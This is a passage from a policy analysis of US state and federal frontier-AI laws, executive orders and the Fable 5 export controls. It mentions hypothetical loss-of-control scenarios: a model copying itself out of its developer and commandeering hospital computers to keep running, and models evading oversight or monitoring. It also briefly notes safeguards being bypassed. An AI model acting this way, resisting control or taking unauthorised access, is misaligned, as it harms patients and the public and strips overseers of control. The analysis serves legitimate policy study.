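The public learns much less about internal use than the state does. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation. A company could use an unreleased model to write most of its code for a year without publishing a report on it.

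### Harms outside the definition

The "single incident" condition excludes harm that builds up from many small events. If a model helped 2,000 unconnected fraudsters steal $1 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but each theft would fall far below the threshold. The acts do not define "incident", so a program that spread by itself through thousands of hospitals might count as a single incident, even if each hospital lost little. A federal draft from June 2026 copied most of the definition but left out the single-incident condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

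Gradual loss of human influence fits the definition even less well. Companies and governments might spend a decade handing decisions to AI systems, each time for a good commercial reason, until people could no longer regain the power to make them. No model would have evaded anyone's control, and there would be no single, datable incident to report.

The definition can apply as usual when several agents acting together are all copies of one company's model, but it is harder to apply when the agents come from different companies. One company's agent could find a flaw in a power station's software, another's could write code to exploit it, and a third's could run the code. The third model may then have committed a cyberattack, while the first two would have done work that security researchers do every day. Each developer has to report only incidents involving its own models, and possibly none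 of them can see the whole sequence.

A dangerous model trained with little computing power falls outside the main duties. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts a similar criticism of SB 1047, that a fixed threshold could capture routine development while missing smaller models trained more efficiently. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that developers would have a strong incentive to count their computing power in ways that keep them under the threshold, much as people split up bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

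Specialised models may fall outside these laws, whatever their size. A model trained only on protein sequences could be very useful to someone designing a pathogen, but it is probably not a foundation model, because its training data is not broad.

California's whistleblower rules are wider, covering risks from any foundation model, whatever its training compute, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. They could therefore protect an employee responsible for safety who discloses a catastrophic danger from a small model, even though the company would have no duty to report an incident involving that model.

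Leaving a risk off these lists does less damage than leaving it off the list of matters that a federal preemption law reserves to the states. All three acts preserve duties under other laws, so an injured person can still sue for negligence where the ordinary rules allow it. The state can also pass another statute.

### Updating the definitions

From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so its review can address the problem of small models. The department does not have to consider the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so the act requires nobody to check whether the list of dangers is still right.

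New York and Illinois have broader reviews that start later. Their agencies must publish yearly reports with any recommended updates to the acts, beginning in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. New York's office can also make rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could probably ask developers for more information after an incident, but a rule that added a new kind of catastrophic risk could be challenged as an attempt to rewrite the statute. Changing the list of catastrophic risks therefore almost certainly requires a new law in all three states.

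### Local rules and federal standards

SB 53 preempts local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Because the act defines that term narrowly, the preemption is also narrow. San Francisco could not write its own rules on weapons assistance, but this clause would not stop it from regulating an unlisted harm, such as small frauds that add up. Bullock recommends a similar approach to federal preemption.

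Illinois's act goes much further, making the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". Chicago therefore cannot regulate them, even for dangers that the state act does not cover. This is a small case of null preemption. New York's act has no clause on local rules.

The three laws can also defer to federal standards. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then comply with California's reporting rules by choosing to follow the federal standard. If it breaks that standard, it violates state law, so even voluntary federal guidance can become binding on a developer that chooses to follow it. New York has a similar system but requires copies of the federal reports.

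Illinois goes further and lets developers satisfy its whole act by following a designated federal standard, but only if that standard also requires equivalent independent audits and addresses catastrophic risk in an equivalent way.

### The case for a narrow definition

A narrow definition gives developers and courts something definite to apply. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* argues that the catastrophic-risk standard turns abstract debates about safety into a duty that regulators and courts can evaluate. This is true of the casualty threshold, but less true of phrases like "evading the control" or "meaningful human oversight". Legislators could also provide certainty with a longer list if they wrote each item precisely.

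Cost and politics are stronger reasons for the short list of risks. The legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 over concerns that it was too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a technology trade association. CSIS also found that the heaviest state proposals failed while more modest ones became law. A legislator who wanted some protection against loss of control therefore had good reason to accept a short list that included it.

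Constitutional limits are another reason for caution, although they affect where a law applies more than which risks it names. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and MultiState suggests this may help it withstand legal challenges. Companies could also challenge a law with a vaguer list of harms, though courts usually tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones.

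The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, partly defends the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument for letting developers revise their own safety methods, as all three acts do. It is a weaker argument for the list of risks, which stays fixed while the technology changes. A developer can update its tests for weapons assistance every month, but the acts do not require it to publish anything about a danger outside their definition of catastrophic risk.

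Another AEI commentator, Howell (2026), would address many of the missing risks in the industries that use AI. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* argues that managing risks there matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers should not have to do it alone. This seems right for the accident at the chemical plant, since workplace and environmental regulators already oversee such plants and know more about them than an AI company does. It works less well for harm caused jointly by several companies' agents, or for a gradual loss of human influence, because neither belongs to any one industry.

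## The December 2025 executive order and the March 2026 recommendations to Congress

On 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate removed the moratorium from the tax bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order cannot displace state law, so Trump directed federal agencies to pressure the states in other ways while the White House prepared a proposal for Congress, which it published in March 2026. Both documents list subjects that would stay with the states, and neither list includes catastrophic risk.

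### The order's instructions

The White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Most of its other sections assign a task, and the reserved list in section 8(b) applies to only one of those tasks.

| Section | Instruction | Does the reserved list apply? |
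|---|---|---|
| 3 | The attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | No |
| 4 | The Commerce Department publishes an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days | No |
| 5(a) | The Commerce Department denies some broadband money to the states with those laws | No |
| 5(b) | All agencies consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants | No |
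| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission considers a federal reporting standard that would displace conflicting state laws | No |
| 7 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when consumer-protection law displaces state laws that alter AI outputs | No |
| 8(a) | Two White House advisers draft legislation to preempt state AI laws | Yes |

Under section 8(b), the two advisers may not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state AI laws relating to:

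- child safety protections
- AI computing and data-centre infrastructure, except for generally applicable permitting reforms
- state governments' own procurement and use of AI
- "other topics as shall be determined"

Section 8(b) gives the states little protection even on the listed subjects. Congress does not have to follow the recommendation, and under section 9 the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the federal government. If the task force sued a state over a child safety law, the state could not rely on section 8(b) in court.

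The fourth item leaves the list open without specifying who may add to it or on what grounds. The advisers could have used it to exempt state laws on catastrophic risk without asking the president for a new order.

The Commerce Department's evaluation must at least identify laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. The disclosure test threatens laws like California's SB 53, which depend on mandatory reporting. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech, because it probably compelled speech. California could answer that a state may require companies to report plain facts, such as a death or the theft of a model. The duty to publish assessments of catastrophic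 risk would be harder to defend, since such assessments involve more opinion.

A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 named SB 53 and criticised it as a burdensome disclosure law based on speculation. The signed text names only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Riana Pfefferkorn points out in *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws* that section 8(b) was not in the leaked draft. Colorado's law was probably easier to attack in public than a law about mass casualties. But removing SB 53's name gave it no legal protection, because the Commerce Department can still list it and the task force can still challenge it.

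### Whether the list protects child safety laws

Pfefferkorn accepts that section 8(b) formally limits only the recommendation to Congress, but predicts that officials will treat it as policy for the whole order. Dozens of states have laws against AI-made child sexual abuse material. These laws mostly punish the people who create or share the images, so they hardly burden AI companies, and suing to overturn them would be politically disastrous. The government also lacks the staff to challenge every state AI law, and the list in section 8(b) gives officials a simple way to decide which ones to leave alone.

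Pfefferkorn also expects the administration not to challenge state laws on chatbots and children, even if they literally require a model to alter a truthful output. A state might, for example, bar chatbots from telling minors how to make a noose.

If this is right, the list puts laws on catastrophic risk in more danger, because officials who ignore child safety laws have more time to spend on the broad AI governance laws of states like Colorado and California. Pfefferkorn expected those laws to be the main targets.

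Other readers were less sure that officials would extend the list beyond section 8. Shortly after the order appeared, lawyers at Morrison Foerster (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether the Commerce Department would list California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that includes protections for minors. The White House has since said it won't target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

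A dispute over a Minnesota law has partly tested the prediction. In May 2026, the state banned AI tools that let users "nudify" pictures of people, by a combined vote of 197 to 1. The law makes websites and apps liable for up to $500,000, whether or not they knew what a user was doing, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the ban. On 18 August, the Justice Department filed a statement arguing that the ban went further than federal law and could cover an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The department cited the December order in its filing, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

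The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* stresses that the state's AI nudification ban also covers child sexual abuse material. A federal judge refused on 4 September to block the law during the lawsuit, and the office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) described it as still in effect. But CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that an appeals court put it on hold, so its status has been less settled than the state's account suggests.

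In its filing, the Justice Department was willing to attack a law that protects children when the law put the duty on an AI company and not just on its users. The filing does not refute Pfefferkorn outright, because the ban also protects adults, the department said it shared the state's aim, and it took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

### The Utah bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had managed a team at Google, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, on 19 January 2026. The bill would have made frontier AI companies publish plans for safety and for protecting children, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It would also have protected whistleblowers and required summaries of risk assessments (Mintz, 2026), and the news site PPC Land reports that it capped penalties at $1 million. A state House committee approved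 it unanimously.

On 12 February, the White House sent the majority leader of the Utah Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which declares the administration "categorically opposed" to the bill and calls it "unfixable". Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, publicly objected to the pressure, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports that on 3 March more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease off, citing the carve-outs in the December order.

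Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* reports that the bill "quickly died". The memo probably helped to kill it, although some Utah senators had their own doubts. One was Daniel McCay, whom Fiefia was challenging in a primary election. McCay was glad the bill had failed and noted that it went beyond child safety.

One possible explanation, based on McCay's point and consistent with Pfefferkorn's prediction, is that the White House objected only to the duties on frontier developers. But in that case Utah could have fixed the bill by deleting those duties, and the memo called the bill unfixable. With only one sentence as evidence, nobody outside the White House can be sure.

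Either way, the next legislator who wants to protect children from chatbots has good reason to leave catastrophic risk out of the bill. Sponsors of a bill on child safety alone can at least argue that it is on the reserved list. In Utah, combining the two subjects did not visibly protect the frontier provisions and may have led to the loss of the child safety provisions too.

### What the agencies have done

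The Justice Department first intervened against a state AI law on 24 April 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI had sued Colorado over its law on algorithmic discrimination two weeks earlier. The Justice Department (2026) cited a carve-out as a reason to strike the law down. It argued that the law denied people equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups, while exempting algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

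A magistrate judge soon suspended enforcement after xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked to delay the case. They made the request because they thought legislators might change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). In May, legislators replaced the law with rules on disclosure and consumer rights that take effect in January 2027, PPC Land reports. The federal pressure may have contributed, but xAI sued first, and the legislature might have rewritten the law anyway. An equal-protection argument would also help little against SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which do not regulate discrimination.

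The Commerce Department's evaluation was due on 11 March. It had not appeared by 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Two other parts of the order depend on it. The broadband condition applies to states whose laws the evaluation identifies as onerous, and the Federal Communications Commission's 90-day deadline to begin work on a reporting standard starts only when the department publishes the evaluation.

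The broadband money is about $21 billion left over from the programme that Senator Cruz had tried to use for the moratorium. In March the agency in charge postponed its guidance, including on which states would be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September it opened a new round of grants for building networks and left other uses to "subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). The order's condition covers only those other uses. States were still waiting for the guidance at the end of September, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

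In July, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to release a draft of its policy statement for comment. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. The FTC (2026) reasons that a company deceives its users if it secretly steers a model's answers towards an ideological goal, and that federal law impliedly preempts a state law that coerces a company into doing so, to the extent that the two laws conflict. Its main example is again Colorado.

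This theory could also affect state laws against misuse. A state law requiring models to withhold accurate instructions for growing a pathogen would alter a truthful output, just as the law about nooses would. However, Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company can avoid liability under the draft by telling users clearly and prominently what its model aims to do. A developer could announce that its model refuses to help with pathogens, and nobody would be deceived. Arnold & Porter expects states to make a related argument, that risk-management rules can coexist with honest disclosure.

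The order seems to have deterred few legislators outside Utah. The Associated Press found that by June, states had introduced more AI bills than the year before, including some by Republicans. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's law on frontier models, dismissed the threat, calling her state "pretty independent."

### The March 2026 recommendations

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to leave three powers to the states. States could still enforce generally applicable laws against AI developers and users, including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They could also use zoning law to decide where AI infrastructure goes and set rules for their own use of AI, for instance in policing and schools.

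The White House also asks Congress to stop states from doing three things:

- regulating AI development
- unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it
- penalising AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models"

Section 8(b) of the order protected any otherwise lawful state AI law relating to child safety, while the recommendations reserve only "generally applicable" laws protecting children. A ban on child sexual abuse material would qualify, even when AI made the images. Connecticut's new rules for companion chatbots might not, because they apply only to AI, but they could still remain in force if Congress did not consider them an undue burden.

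Under the recommendations, Congress would also require AI services to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm if minors are likely to use them. A child in Connecticut would therefore keep some protection even if the state's rules no longer applied.

The carve-outs leave states much less room to regulate catastrophic risk. The ban on state regulation of AI development has no "undue burden" test, so even a light state law could be preempted. Much of SB 53 and similar laws probably would be. A state might argue that a company's internal use of a finished model is not "development", but that argument would be weak where the company uses the model to build its successor.

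Only one passage in the recommendations concerns frontier capabilities. It asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand what frontier models can do, and that they make plans to "mitigate potential concerns", partly by consulting developers. This would help the government to notice a danger. But developers would not have to test anything, report an incident or let an official see an unreleased model. The White House also asks Congress not to create any new body to make rules for AI. (A separate executive order in June 2026 dealt with federal testing.)

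### The administration's reasons

The recommendations call AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. That is a strong reason for the federal government to set the rules for frontier models, since a model trained in Texas can cause harm in every state and interests foreign intelligence services. But it is not a reason to ask so little of developers once the federal government has removed the states' rules.

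The December order repeats two arguments made for the moratorium, that American companies are in a race with foreign rivals and that fifty sets of rules are hard on start-ups. The second argument has some force against laws like Colorado's, which apply to many ordinary businesses, but less against the three frontier laws, whose heaviest duties fall only on large developers.

The order also includes the complaint that some states regulate beyond their borders. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) by upholding a California pork rule that mostly affected farmers in other states. The order's complaint about ideological bias does not apply to the frontier laws, which do not require models to give particular answers.

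This approach rests on a belief that existing law already deals with most harms. Attorney General Todd Blanche opposed new AI laws on that ground in September 2026 (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, members of Congress told the Commerce Department that laws of general applicability "already protect consumers from many AI risks". Under the March recommendations, little besides those laws would still apply to loss of control and misuse.

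### General law and loss of control

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself out of the company that built it and takes over computers in a hospital to keep itself running. The hospital's systems fail and a patient dies. The patient's family could sue the developer for negligence, but they would have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a death of a kind the developer could have foreseen.

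Duty might be the easiest part of a negligence claim to prove, because courts generally expect people to avoid creating risks of physical injury to others. A lack of reasonable care is harder to prove, because companies have been building such models for only a few years and have no settled practice for containing them. The best evidence might be the developer's own safety framework, if the developer promised a precaution in it and then skipped that precaution. A federal law that displaced state requirements to publish those frameworks could therefore also weaken negligence suits, even if its text preserved them.

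The family would also need to know whom to sue. The records linking the intruding program to a particular company would mostly be on that company's servers. A court can order a defendant to hand over records, but only after somebody has identified the defendant. Without a duty to report incidents, the hospital might never learn that the failure wasn't an ordinary cyberattack.

If nobody had been hurt, the hospital might recover little. Most states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses between strangers, and courts could disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

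Product liability helps victims because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. But it normally applies to products that have been sold or distributed, and this model was never released. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. Many states require the victim to show that a safer design was feasible, which would take expensive experts and access to the model.

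The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful, but the effect weakens as the possible harm grows. A start-up worth $2 billion can lose no more than $2 billion, whether its model does $2 billion of damage or $200 billion. Its owners therefore have too little reason to pay for precautions against the larger disaster. Insurance could help if insurers demanded good security, but general law does not usually require a developer to buy enough coverage.

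State attorneys general can sometimes act before anyone is injured. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that on 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under laws against unfair and deceptive practices, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. These are probably the most useful general laws for safety, because a court can order a company to change its conduct. They work best where a company has made claims to customers, so a company that promised less, or kept its most dangerous model for internal use, would be harder to sue under them.

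The attorneys general do not seem to think their existing powers are enough. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 urged Congress to create a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### Misuse and the bar on penalties

General law deals better with misuse, because there is a person to punish. Someone who uses a model to defraud pensioners or break into a bank commits the same crime as someone who does it without AI. In November 2026, the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

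Punishing the criminal may not be enough when the harm is very large. Someone who releases a pathogen may be dead, abroad or impossible to identify, and could never compensate the victims. The developer could have prevented the release by making its model refuse to help. Courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime, but they make exceptions when the crime was foreseeable. Some have held landlords liable for leaving a building unsecured after repeated break-ins. A victim could argue that a developer that removed its safeguards against biological weapons did something similar.

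The recommendation against penalising developers for third parties' crimes could end that argument, depending largely on what "penalize" means. If it means only fines and criminal penalties, victims could still sue for damages. If it includes damages, the recommendation would conflict with the reserved power to enforce general law against developers, and the White House does not explain which should prevail. Congress could also distinguish between punishing a developer for what a user did and punishing it for its own decision to remove a safeguard, which the recommendation does not do.

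There is a reasonable case for giving developers some protection. A company that makes a word processor is not responsible for the ransom notes people write on it, and a developer that feared liability for every crime might block many legitimate uses. Developers who publish their models' weights cannot control what people do with them. These arguments are persuasive for ordinary fraud, which has many causes and possible defences, but less so for biological weapons, where the model's refusal may be one of the few obstacles.

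Congress has already given the gun industry this kind of protection. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes committed with their weapons. It has several exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. A similar exception for AI would do little unless a law specified how developers must guard against misuse, and the recommendations would stop states from passing such a law for AI development.

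The bar could also cover Minnesota's nudification ban, because the ban holds companies liable for what their users do. It probably would not apply to most cases of loss of control, because an AI agent is not a legal person and there may be no third party who broke the law. A stolen model would be a harder case, because if a thief copied a model from a poorly secured company and it later escaped the thief's control, the company could blame everything that followed on the theft.

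### Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Blackburn, who had abandoned her compromise with Cruz on the moratorium, published her own discussion draft in March 2026. It too would displace state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it would replace them with federal duties. Large developers would have to adopt protocols for managing that risk and report on them to the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of Energy would run a programme to evaluate advanced models for dangers including loss of control.

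Blackburn's draft also takes nearly the opposite approach to liability from the White House recommendations. It would put a duty of care on chatbot developers and let people sue AI developers over defective designs, while the White House asks Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" even in its section on protecting children. Either proposal would override much of California's SB 53, but Blackburn's draft would still require frontier developers to tell a government agency how they plan to prevent a catastrophe.

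## Federal testing of frontier models, from the 2023 order to the 2026 order

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required some AI developers to report to the federal government on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed an order that asks developers to submit models for testing but does not require them to. Biden's order named weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as dangers, while the testing section of Trump's order names only cyber capabilities.

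### The 2023 order

Executive Order 14110 placed its main duties on the developers of "dual-use foundation models". The text in the Federal Register (2023) defines these as broadly applicable models that are good at tasks posing "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety", or that someone could easily modify to be. It then gives three ways in which a model might pose such a risk:

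- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The three dangers are examples, because "such as by" introduces them, so a model that threatened public health in some other way could still have met the definition. California's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, is limited to the items it lists. Because evasion of control was one of the examples, the reasoning in *Begay* could hardly have confined the general words to misuse. The third example covers only evasion by deception or obfuscation, so an agent that openly ignored a stop command could have met the definition only through the general words.

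The 2023 order told the Commerce Department to make developers report their current and planned training runs, the security around their model weights and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government wrote its own guidance on testing, developers had to include any results on biological weapons, software flaws and "self-replication or propagation". These duties applied before a model was released, so they covered an unreleased model that might copy itself out of the company.

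Commerce could set and update the technical thresholds. Until it did, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, which would have covered some of the specialised protein models that the state laws probably miss.

But developers had to report only the tests they had chosen to run, and the reporting duty gave the government no power to stop a release. A later president could also revoke the order, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

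Voluntary testing continued in the Commerce Department, at what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's agreements with developers focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the department's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and that they did not cover some frontier companies.

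### Mythos and the change of policy

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but gave only a handful of organisations access, because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. A legal commentary on Mondaq says that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber can find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, at scale, and that the arrival of such models prompted the June order.

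The administration had opposed new duties on developers for more than a year, and its March recommendations to Congress proposed none on frontier safety. By May it was preparing to vet models before release. In an interview with Lawfare, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, discussed how Mythos had changed the administration's thinking and why the executive branch had no clear legal authority to require vetting.

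An early draft of the order asked for 90 days of access to new models (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects". He had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days.

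### What the 2026 order asks for

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gives several agencies 60 days to create "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and codebreaking, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, while the Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses CAISI, is only consulted.

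The same agencies must design a "voluntary framework" with developers. A company can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The company can work with officials to choose these partners, who get the model early so they can fix their own systems. The order states that nothing in this section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

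| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What developers do | Must report to the government | May offer access to the government |
| Dangers named | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Dangers not named | Covered if they pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety | Not covered |
| How a model qualifies | Published computing thresholds at first | Classified cyber benchmark |
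| Timing | From the planning of training | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The risks in the 2026 order do not include loss of control or biological weapons. A model could be the best in the world at helping a novice grow a pathogen and still not be covered if its hacking ability were mediocre.

The cyber benchmark may give some indirect warning about loss of control, since a model that cannot break into computers will find it harder to escape from its developer's. But the benchmark measures what a model can do when asked, and the order does not tell anyone to investigate whether a model would try to escape unprompted. A company could also keep using a model internally for an indefinite period without reaching the 30-day window, which depends on a planned release.

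Section 4 of the order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". This helps with deliberate misuse, but if an agent broke into a hospital's network without its operator intending it, prosecutors would struggle to find anyone with the guilty state of mind these crimes generally require.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum issued three days later says that the AI systems national security agencies adopt should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This protects the government as a customer, but the memorandum does not apply to the models that everyone else uses.

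### The Fable 5 export controls

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards meant to make it fit for general use. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around some of those safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

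No federal statute specifies when an official may withdraw an AI model from the market because it is dangerous, and Trump's order disclaimed any licensing power. Commerce therefore used export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

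The second provision was a poor fit because the letter covered every foreign person worldwide. A contributor to the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the letter also failed to explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. But Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply with the directive, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, and its customers had no notice. One customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the judge with little to decide.

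There was also no public process for weighing the evidence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. It called the flaw minor and claimed that other public models could do the same things. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. But Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to play down the problem. The Atlantic Council also cites an unnamed White House official, who told Politico that the government had pleaded with the company for hours before turning to export controls. Because the government never published its evidence, outsiders cannot tell who was right.

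The secrecy also encouraged suspicion about the government's motives. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* mentions speculation that the government was singling the company out. Commerce has often sent such private letters to companies exporting chips to China, but never one this broad. If Commerce had published criteria for restricting a model, people could have checked whether it applied them evenly.

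The letter left many other companies less certain of the law too. Commerce had advised in three opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export, and all three were still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. Mayer Brown warns that if the letter's reasoning is correct, any company whose AI products have foreign users or foreign engineers could need a licence.

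Two weeks after the first letter, Commerce let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Some of these commitments resemble the cooperation that the June order described as voluntary.

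Testing before release did not prevent the dispute. According to Anthropic, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute both helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Biden's order would not have prevented the dispute either. It would have classified Fable as a dual-use model regardless of its safeguards and given the Commerce Department more information, but the department would still have had no power to act on it.

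Export law would be even less effective against loss of control, because it restricts who may have access to a technology, and an agent that escapes its developer is dangerous no matter who was using it. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, its American employees and customers could lawfully have kept using both models.

The Atlantic Council's commentator proposes that Congress require published criteria, a written finding sent to congressional committees within 48 hours, and automatic expiry after 30 days. These rules would have made the decision easier to contest, though the expiry would not have shortened an 18-day restriction. The bigger problem is that the finding must show "broad, ongoing harm". This would prevent the government from withdrawing a model that was about to help someone release a pathogen, or one that had begun to evade its developer's monitoring but had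 not yet hurt anybody.

### An unpublished framework

The voluntary programme meanwhile developed case by case. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few vetted organisations, under pressure from the administration. It objected to making "this kind of government access process" the long-term default, according to RANE (2026). The general release followed on 9 July. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that month.

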